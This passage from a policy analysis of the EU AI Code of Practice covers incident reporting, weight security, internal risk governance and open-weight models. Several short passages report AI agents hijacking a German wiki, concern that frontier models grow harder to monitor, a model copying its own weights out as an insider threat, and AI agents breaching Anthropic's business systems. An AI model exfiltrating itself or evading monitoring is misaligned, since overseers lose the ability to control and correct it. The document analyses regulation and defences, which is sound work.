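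The wiki case is even harder to classify. The agents exchanged messages on the site for two months, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters article in which Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. Regnier would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The AI Office does not publish incident reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

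The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. If the takeover was a serious breach, a report in early September would have been late, because Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

Papadatos predicted in AI Frontiers that incident reporting would give regulators "real-time visibility" into emerging risks. The wiki and RubyGems cases happened in the spring but became public only around September, after outsiders had investigated. Better monitoring might have helped, and a duty to report near misses and unexplained behaviour would have. Shorter deadlines would not have helped, because a deadline applies only once the company has noticed the incident.

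### The Commission's questions

Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that he also mentioned the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had already sent leading developers general requests for information in August, and in October it turned to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

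Both companies had by then provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, a Commission spokesperson described what it wanted to know. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the main questions:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
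- whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

An incident report under the Code should already cover the harm, the victims and the company's response. The AI Office may therefore have received no report on some of the incidents, or may have found that the reports lacked detail. It may also have wanted to know about events that the companies did not consider serious.

Both companies replied. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the answers, and neither it nor the companies had published them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

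Such an investigation might focus more on risk assessment than on late reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. That case would rest on the Act's separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from a model's development. The Commission could then avoid arguing over whether each intrusion was a "serious incident", but it would still have to show that the research exemption did not cover the tests.

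## Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and use it without the developer being able to monitor them. Commitment 6 of the Code (full text reproduced by Zacherl) requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure so that the risks from theft, leaks and unauthorised access remain acceptable. The duty lasts until the weights are public or securely deleted.

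### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a leading model requires huge amounts of computation, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research institute RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids these costs. RAND estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

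This has probably already happened. By RAND's count, at least one leading model had leaked beyond recall by 2024, and possibly a second.

Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are so large. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but the weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which gives the security team much longer to notice a theft. Copying 2 terabytes takes about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes per second, but 23 days at 1 megabyte per second.

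### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences must stop. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the goal must cover at least two groups:

- Non-state outsiders: a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major tools for attacking computer systems, but no access to the company.
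- Insiders: people or AI systems that already have access to sensitive resources. Examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies its own weights to another system. Accidental leaks also count.

The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code does not specify whether these include foreign governments, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to justify to the AI Office leaving them out, since governments are likely to want to steal such a model.

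### The objectives in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires defences that meet the Security Goal. Appendix 4 lists the minimum objectives, with one or more measures for achieving each.

| Area | What the signatory must achieve | Example of a listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders off its networks, and reduce the risks from phishing, malware, portable devices and software flaws | Multi-factor authentication |
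| Stored weights | Know where every copy is, prevent unauthorised copying, and protect weights in storage, in transit and in use, including from physical access | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Software with access to weights | Admit only the people and programs that need access, find flaws in the software, and make it hard to extract weights | A check at least every six months on who has access |
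| Insiders | Keep hostile applicants out of sensitive jobs, train staff to recognise threats, stop models from copying themselves out, and prevent sabotage of training | Background checks |
| Checking the defences | Test networks, buildings and staff, let outsiders report flaws, and detect and respond to attacks | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems |

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report. It may also introduce the defences in stages as its models become more capable.

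Companies may find it difficult to keep track of every copy of a model's weights, and they cannot encrypt or monitor copies they do not know about. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

The Code is less strict about outside testing of security than of models. A signatory needs independent reviewers to validate its defences only if its own expertise is inadequate, and it judges this itself. Its own staff can do the red-teaming. Signatories also run bug bounties, which bring in outsiders, but these cover only public-facing systems.

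The Code's rules on testing models can also make security harder. External evaluators may need a version of the model with few safeguards, and every extra person with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. Signatories must consider this risk when they give evaluators access, and the evaluators' right to access does not override the rule on background checks.

### RAND's security levels

To help companies and governments discuss how much protection a model needs, RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, and proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop:

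- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also have the defences for SL1 and SL2. For example, a company at SL2 stores weights only on servers. At SL3 it also requires staff to use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4 it adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND describes these lists as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

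The minimum Security Goal is closest to RAND's SL3 because it covers well-resourced criminals and insiders, but the match is approximate. The Code does not require a particular RAND level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their defences with. If a signatory also expects attacks by governments, its goal moves towards SL4 or SL5.

The measures in Appendix 4 fall short of a full SL3 system. Many of them appear in RAND's lists for SL1 to SL3, and one, hardware that protects weights while a model is running, appears at SL4. But RAND's SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, a well-funded outside team to attack the system, and suppliers whose security matches the company's own, none of which Appendix 4 requires. RAND makes outside reviews mandatory from SL2 upwards, while the Code requires them only if a company lacks expertise.

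A signatory could therefore implement every listed measure and still miss its Security Goal. That would not satisfy the Code, because Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the goal, including those on the list. The AI Office should ask both whether the company has completed the list and whether its defences would stop the named attackers.

### How much security is enough, and how to provide it

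Stelling and colleagues scored companies' 2025 frameworks separately on whether they stated how much security was enough and whether they described actual measures.

| Question | Company | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much security is enough? | G42 | 90% | Detailed protection for each capability level |
| | Google DeepMind | 75% | RAND levels, with reasons for each |
| | Meta | 75% | Limits on access at each capability level |
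| | OpenAI | 10% | No statement of what would be sufficient |
| What are the measures? | Amazon | 74% | Nearly three pages on its security systems |
| | Microsoft | 49% | Specific measures for high-risk models |
| | Anthropic | 40% | Detail for its second safety level, but only broad outcomes for the third |
| | OpenAI | 40% | Detail for the High level, but not for Critical |
| | Meta | 10% | Little detail |
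| | xAI | 0% | Only a statement that it had "appropriate" security standards |

The Code requires both a security goal and the measures to meet it, so a company can do well on one and fail the other. Meta explained the level of protection it wanted but said little about how it would achieve this. OpenAI described many defences for models at the High level, but outsiders could not tell which attackers they would stop.

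A company could score high on the first question without having a Security Goal, because the Code requires a signatory to name attackers, while SaferAI also gave credit for other ways of defining enough security. At its Critical level, for instance, Meta limited access to "a small number of experts", which is useful but does not identify the attackers Meta wanted to stop. G42 came closer to the Code by naming state-sponsored groups, organised crime and terrorists. Google DeepMind named attackers indirectly by using RAND's security levels, which are defined by the attackers they cover.

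Google DeepMind also argued for increasing security as models improve, because unrestricted access to an advanced model could help an attacker build even more powerful ones. The harm from a theft would then go beyond what the stolen model could do itself.

Amazon describes its security measures in enough detail to compare them with individual items in the Code. It specifies a 256-bit encryption standard, which matches the strength the Code requires. It protects its encryption keys with a certified key management service, while the Code lists a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores keys. Under the Code, Amazon could keep its own method if it showed that the method protected the weights equally well.

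Companies did worst at showing that their measures were sufficient. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less. Amazon scored highest, with 50%, because it used mathematical methods to verify some of its defences. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to check their security, and each scored 25% for it. These low scores matter for the Code because a signatory must explain in its Model Report how its measures meet its Security Goal.

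### Changes in 2026

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, follows Appendix 4 closely, with four headings that nearly match the Code's. But it does not name any attackers. OpenAI writes that its measures serve "the goals described above", and the preceding text mentions only keeping its critical assets confidential, intact and available, which are general goals that would also apply to a bank's customer records.

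The table compares OpenAI's public text with the Security Goal and some of the Appendix 4 measures.

| The Code | OpenAI's public text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A Security Goal that names attackers | No attackers named | Missing |
| A register of every place that stores weights | Detailed logging and continuous monitoring, but no register | Partial |
| At least 256-bit encryption | Encryption in storage and in transit, with no stated strength | Partial |
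| Access checks at least every six months | "Regular review" of access | Vaguer |
| Background checks on staff and contractors | Screening of employees and contractors | Match |
| Isolation to stop models from copying themselves out | Isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default | Match |
| Checks for tampering with training data | No mention | Missing |
| Outside security reviews, if needed | External assessments and audits | Match |

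OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, and the document only summarises its full framework, so OpenAI may have defences that it does not list. The absence of a Security Goal is more surprising, because OpenAI could have named the attackers in one sentence. Without that goal, a reader cannot judge whether the listed defences are strong enough.

OpenAI also does not explain how its defences increase with its risk tiers. The Preparedness Framework, which does link security to capability, describes the measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones. OpenAI's public frameworks are therefore least specific about security for the models whose theft could do the most damage, which now include Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

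Anthropic's score is also out of date because it is based on the policy as it stood before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic now explains how it protects weights in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has no heading on weight protection. This does not necessarily mean that Google has moved away from the RAND levels in its 2025 framework, because a report on one model does not have to repeat company-wide policy.

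### Researchers enter Anthropic's business systems

Two events in October 2026 tested parts of these defences. In neither case did anyone report the theft of weights.

The security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the data involved included meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

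Both sides had reasons to present the incident favorably to themselves. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) links Cathedral to the owner of a competing AI business, and Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers. Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both agreed that the researchers had gained access to internal systems.

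Anthropic's defences did not fully meet the Code's first objective, preventing unauthorised access to networks. They did better on detection and response. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The word "some" suggests that its monitoring missed the rest.

It is harder to tell whether the protection around the weights worked, because the researchers may have failed to reach them or may not have tried. Access to business systems can also be one step in a longer attack. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights, and private information about staff could help an attacker choose whom to target.

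The incident also exposed a gap in Appendix 4, because it involved software from outside suppliers. The Code requires software updates and reviews of any software with access to weights, but has no general objective for suppliers' security. RAND recommends reviewing suppliers from SL2 upwards. A signatory should do the same if attackers could reach the weights through its suppliers, since it has to meet its Security Goal even where Appendix 4 lists no relevant objective.

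The minimum outside attacker in the Code's security goal is a team of about ten professionals working for several months. If AI agents can do much of that work in hours, as Cathedral's speed suggests they might, a small group could soon match that team at a much lower cost. The Code requires defences against attackers "roughly comparable" to such a team, so signatories should consider what attackers can achieve with AI as well as how many people they employ.

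### An engineer's arrest at OpenAI

The second event involved an alleged insider. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October. According to officials cited in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

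If the allegation is true, the case fits the Code's definition of an insider threat. The company found the device, which is some evidence that its checks worked, but they may have worked slowly, since the device could have been there for some time.

The Code's measures against insiders would have helped only partly. Background checks apply to people who have or might get access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them, and an engineer may not be one of them. The Code also calls for regular inspections of data centres and "other sensitive working environments" for unauthorised devices. But those inspections are meant to protect machines that hold weights, so a signatory could reasonably conclude that they do not cover a conference room.

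A recording of a meeting could reveal how a company trains its models, even if it revealed no weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this knowledge is spread across documents, code and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of it away. A leak could let competitors catch up and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. RAND proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting this knowledge.

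Commitment 6 covers models and their physical infrastructure, but not know-how as such. A company could keep its weights secure while someone stole the methods needed to build a similar model. The thief would still have to pay for training, which makes stealing methods less immediately dangerous than stealing the weights, though a government or large company could afford it.

### Whether companies should publish the details

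Companies have good reason to keep some security information private. Attackers can see from a complete list of defences which ones are missing, and a precise description of a company's monitoring could help them avoid detection. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share some security information with outsiders.

The Code largely addresses this objection by requiring less disclosure to the public than to the regulator. A signatory must tell the AI Office its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal, but it can leave sensitive details out of any public summary.

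Secrecy is also easier to justify for measures than for goals. If a company says it defends against criminal groups and insiders, attackers learn little they could not have guessed. It is harder for a company to decide whether to admit that it cannot yet stop a government, because the admission could attract an attack. But G42 and Amazon published more than most companies, which suggests that developers can share some useful detail safely.

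Confidential reporting has its own risk, because the AI Office becomes an attractive target if several companies send it full descriptions of their defences. The Code lets companies submit reports through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, but that channel protects the information only in transit, so the AI Office also has to protect it after it arrives.

Officials must also be able to check what companies tell them. In a report on security rules in high-risk sectors such as nuclear power and health care, RAND identifies verification and enforcement as essential parts of an effective system. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with pay high enough to attract leading technical experts. Without that expertise, the AI Office might be unable to tell, even from a complete description of a company's defences,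 whether they would stop the attackers named in the company's Security Goal.

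## Who is responsible for systemic risk inside a company

A signatory's tests, acceptance criteria and security measures depend on people in the company with the authority to carry them out. Commitment 8 of the Code requires the signatory to decide who those people are, give them adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The signatory's framework, which the AI Office can read, must also describe how the company divides responsibility.

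### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, defines four responsibilities and suggests who might hold each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Example of a holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A risk committee or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of Research or Head of Product |
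| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management, checking it and conducting risk assessments | Chief Risk Officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | Head of Internal Audit |

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that is good at exploiting software flaws. The Head of Product owns the risk and has to make sure the launch plan includes the necessary safeguards. The Chief Risk Officer has the model assessed and objects if the product team wants to skip a test. The Head of Internal Audit later examines whether the tests and safeguards were good enough, and reports to the board's risk committee.

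Signatories may divide the work to suit their own structure, but the Code describes an example arrangement in some detail. A signatory that follows it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met Measure 8.1, though this presumption does not cover compliance with the AI Act.

In the model arrangement, the executives who own the risks also run the research or product work that creates them, so they can change or delay an AI model. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not run any of that work. Otherwise, someone under pressure to launch a model could also be responsible for finding reasons not to launch it.

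The Code allows an independent council or similar body to oversee systemic risk instead of a board committee. At smaller companies, one board member can take on the oversight, and the board can provide its own assurance by periodically assessing how the company manages risk.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide risk management similarly, into "three lines of defence". Archer, a supplier of risk management software, places the managers who run the business in the first line, risk and compliance staff in the second, and those who provide independent assurance in the third. The first line corresponds to ownership in the Code, the second to support and monitoring, and the third to assurance. The board oversees all three.

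Financial firms have found that the three lines model can fail even when the organisation chart looks right. FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, warns that a poor culture undermines well-designed policies. It also advises care with intermediate lines, such as a "1.5" line, because they can fragment responsibility. An AI company could accidentally create one by asking safety researchers in a product team both to build a safeguard and to judge whether it is good enough.

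### Who can provide assurance

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who examine a company's controls and report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the profession back to the 1930s and describe it as standard in publicly listed companies and financial services. They propose that auditors at AI companies work at three levels:

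- the model, including whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves;
- the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights;
- governance, including who can approve a release and whether anyone can override a safety decision.

Governance audits cost the least and disrupt development the least, because auditors can rely mainly on interviews and documents. But their findings may not reflect what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had left known software flaws unpatched.

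Companies must also choose between internal and external auditors. Employees know the systems and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but people outside the company may doubt their impartiality. An external firm looks more independent, but it needs access to secrets and may want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in specialists. That person could keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company, but the specialists would then be able to verify less. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's responses about detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the underlying evidence.

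Annual audits, which are usual for high-risk areas in other industries, may be too infrequent for AI models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between audits. They consider annual audits suitable for governance, which changes slowly, and recommend more frequent ones after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capabilities. A company could also commission a narrower review that takes six to eight weeks.

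Outside evaluators working inside a company could add to this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. The Code requires external assurance only "as appropriate", so signatories do not have to host such evaluators.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the signatory's management bodies to make sure people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because even a risk officer with a large team cannot test a model properly if the research department has reserved all the company's chips for training. The Code sets no minimum budget, but the resources must be appropriate for the risks.

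Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, which is harder to measure. The Code gives examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- leaders explain the framework to staff;
- employees can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
- employees use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report;
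- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are examples, and a signatory does not have to show all of them, so two companies could choose very different evidence. A company with unhappy safety staff could point to its annual whistleblower email instead of running a survey. The chairs who led the drafting thought legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for disclosures about AI, with the option of anonymity.

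Some companies had already made strong promises about letting staff raise concerns. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. They gave OpenAI 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit in its framework to non-retaliation.

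### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

Phrases such as "suitable" and "as appropriate" leave signatories unsure how much Commitment 8 demands. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret the Commitment and, in particular, what providers should prioritise when they implement it. The listed author is the European Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office's safety unit. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

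The study uses three standard methods of legal interpretation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation considers the surrounding text and related laws, and teleological interpretation looks at the rule's purpose. The study also applies general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that rules should have practical effect. It then compares the Measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries. On this basis, it sets implementation priorities for each of the three Measures and adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

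The method of interpretation can change the answer. For example, under Measure 8.1, signatories are to give responsibilities to internal assurance providers "if available". Taken literally, those words let a company without internal auditors carry on without them. But the Measure's model arrangement includes an internal audit function "or equivalent", and only smaller companies get a simpler alternative, so large companies have less freedom than the literal reading suggests. The rule's purpose also supports the stricter reading, because a board cannot oversee risks if it hears about them only from the people who create them.

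Signatories have agreed to read the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office. The study may not count as official guidance, and its checklist does not add duties to the Code. But the study comes from the department that supervises signatories, so a signatory that departs from the checklist should be ready to explain why.

### Bodies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table matches the bodies in three developers' frameworks to the Code's four responsibilities, using the versions of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025. "Empty" means that Stelling and colleagues identified no post or body with that responsibility, although the company may have one that its framework does not mention.

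| Responsibility | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of Directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee of the board | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", not named |
| Ownership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership", with no individual named | Empty |
| Support and monitoring | Possibly the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Empty |
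| Internal assurance | Compliance reviews, but no audit function | Empty | Governance reviews, with no body named |
| External assurance | Review of procedures about once a year | Audits of security | Empty |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer appears twice because the officer approves some decisions to train or deploy models, which resembles ownership, and oversees how the company carries out its policy, which resembles monitoring. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which category the post belonged to. Under the Code, that depends partly on the officer's other duties. An officer who also ran research could not be the independent executive in the Code's model arrangement, so Anthropic would have to give the monitoring to someone else.

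The Long-Term Benefit Trust may help Anthropic more under the Code than it did in the SaferAI study. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic only 25% for board-level risk oversight because its board had no dedicated risk committee, whereas the Code accepts another suitable independent body in place of a committee. In 2025 the Trust mainly received reports and gave its views on policy changes, which would have been weak oversight. It has since gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which strengthens the case for counting it under the Code.

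OpenAI's board committee fits the Code closely, since it can review decisions and require reports from the company's leadership, though the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board itself. The framework does not make clear which executive is responsible for a given risk. The Safety Advisory Group does much of the support and monitoring, whereas the Code's model arrangement makes at least one executive responsible for that work. OpenAI could argue that giving this work to a committee suits its structure better.

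Google DeepMind's framework revealed the least about who is responsible for systemic risk. Google has since said that the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's releases, but this does not identify the executives who own the risks.

### SaferAI's governance scores

Anthropic had the highest overall governance score in the SaferAI study, at 49%, followed by G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, and Cohere came last with 7%. The median was 20%, while a company that combined the best practice on every criterion would score 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points is the largest among the four groups of criteria, and the next largest, for treating risks, is 33 points.

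The table shows the criteria closest to the Code's four responsibilities.

| Criterion | Nearest responsibility in the Code | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Oversight | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Named risk owners | Ownership | Microsoft, 75% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Support and monitoring | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0%, so the median was 0% |
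| Internal audit | Assurance | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |

Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are publicly listed, and internal audit is standard in listed companies, so they probably have auditors whom their frameworks do not mention. Their scores may therefore mean that nobody has publicly told those auditors to examine AI risk. If so, they could extend the existing team's remit, while a company without auditors would have to build or hire a team.

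Microsoft led on this criterion with only 50%. Its framework was subject to "independent internal audit", but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks and safeguards or only check that staff had followed procedure.

Some of SaferAI's other criteria go beyond the Code, such as having a management-level committee. G42 scored 90% for a committee that includes its Chief Responsible AI Officer and General Counsel, while the median score was 0%. The Code does not require such a committee, so a company could score 0% on this criterion and still meet Measure 8.1.

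### A committee that checks its own advice

The Code's division of work is hardest to apply when the same committee advises on a release and then checks whether the company followed its advice. Suppose a safety committee recommends releasing a model only if a filter blocks dangerous biology questions from unvetted users. The product team installs the filter, and three months later the committee tells the board that the company followed the recommendation in full.

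Both tasks can belong to support and monitoring, since Measure 8.1 does not forbid it. The committee is well placed to find out whether the product team installed the filter because it knows exactly what it asked for, and it has good reason to complain if the team ignored the request.

A problem arises if the board treats the committee's report as assurance that the risk is under control. Assurance concerns whether the company's measures are adequate, and the filter the committee recommended might have been a poor choice from the start, perhaps because users can get round it by asking in another language. To report that, the committee would have to admit that its own recommendation was wrong.

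The Code does not expressly prohibit people from judging their own advice either. The only explicit separation it makes is between the monitoring executive and the business activities that create risk, and it even allows a "relevant sub-committee" to provide assurance. But it lists assurance as a separate responsibility and includes staff independence among the signs of a healthy risk culture. A company that let people judge their own advice would follow the wording of the Measure but lose much of its benefit.

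A large signatory should therefore let the committee monitor compliance and ask someone else to examine its advice. An internal auditor or outside reviewer could sample past recommendations, test whether the safeguards worked and report directly to the board. The reviewer should not be a recent member of the committee. Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend a cooling-off period before technical staff who become auditors examine controls they helped to design. In a small company, the board could do this review itself.

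### Cheap to create, easy to overrule

Governance is probably the easiest gap to close. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may have an "adoption problem" here, since other industries already use risk officers and audit functions. A company can appoint a risk officer this year and model the role on a competitor's.

The argument against relying on such posts is that a chief executive can ignore the people who hold them. OpenAI's framework stated that its leadership could make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. Stelling and colleagues found that in most of the frameworks, chief executives kept substantial discretion over releases, with too little challenge from the board. A risk officer who has no access to the board and whom the chief executive can dismiss may come to raise only minor objections.

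Microsoft scored 25% and Amazon 21%, although both have long-established corporate governance. Their low scores also suggest that formal governance does not automatically cover AI risk. The two companies may have better arrangements than their frameworks describe, or they may not have adapted their usual ones to AI.

People whose posts give them real powers can still constrain an executive. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision if its members are willing to. Even an officer who can only advise leaves a record, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key risk management decisions and give that information to the AI Office on request. A chief executive who overrules the officer therefore has to expect questions about it.

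A company can easily create these posts, but to make their holders independent it has to pay for auditors who understand AI, protect people who object, and accept that some launches will be late. Without the posts, though, the AI Office would struggle to find out who had objected to a release or whether anyone had been able to object. The Office could test a signatory's arrangements by asking for a recent case in which the risk officer disagreed with executives who wanted to launch, and for the record of what the board did next.

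## How the commitments fit models released with open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model. Its developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back, although several duties in the Code's safety chapter are written as if it could. The AI Act still treats the developer as a provider, because a company that supplies a model free of charge as part of its business counts as putting it on the market.

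### Two exemptions

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and basic information about the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Code's transparency chapter, in Zacherl's copy, repeats this exclusion.

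To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights under a suitable licence. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned its own licence for the successor, Large 4. Amazon's Ergo also has a custom licence, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. A provider could lose the exemption if its custom licence restricted who may use the model, or for what, even if the model posed no systemic risk.

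The second exemption comes from the Code and covers only security. Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once its weights are public. It also does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty has no such exemption, so the Commission could still ask whether a provider's protection was adequate.

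For this comparison, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines "model" as a single version. A developer that publishes one version must therefore keep protecting any more capable version it has not published.

### After the weights are public

The other nine commitments have no exemption for open weights. The table shows how much of each of the ten commitments a developer can still carry out after release.

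| Commitment | What the developer can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 8 and 10: framework, responsibilities and records | Everything | – |
| 2: identifying risks | Look for new risks as people find new uses | – |
| 3: analysing risks | Test its own copy, collect feedback, and watch forums, software repositories and known malware | Log how people use copies on their own machines |
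| 4: deciding whether risk is acceptable | Stop offering the model, or change the licence for new downloads | Recall existing copies |
| 5: safeguards | Publish a safer version, or tools that help others reduce the risk | Make people install the new version or keep the old safeguards |
| 6: security | Protect versions it has not released | Make the published weights secret again |
| 7: Model Report | Update the report | – |
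| 9: serious incidents | Investigate reports and try to reproduce what the model did | See the inputs and outputs behind most incidents |

Developers can still use most of the monitoring methods the Code suggests after publishing a model's weights, because methods such as reporting channels and public leaderboards do not depend on controlling the model. Publishing the weights also helps developers meet their duty to give independent evaluators access, since the Code accepts a public download as a way to do this. But evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which a developer may not want to publish.

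Closed models can be hard to monitor too. Amazon also runs Ergo on its own servers and, according to TrustList, retains no customer data there. Amazon could filter requests as they arrive, but it would have no record of them to search after an incident.

The Code is less clear about when a developer can stop monitoring an open model. It defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the developer retires the model from the market. A developer could delete its download page and argue that the duty had ended, while thousands of copies remained in use. That argument conflicts with the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk, but the wording permits it.

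Measure 4.2 may require a developer to recall a model, which is impossible in practice once the weights have been released openly. The developer can stop supplying the model, but people can keep their copies and pass them on. An order from the Commission would have the same limited effect.

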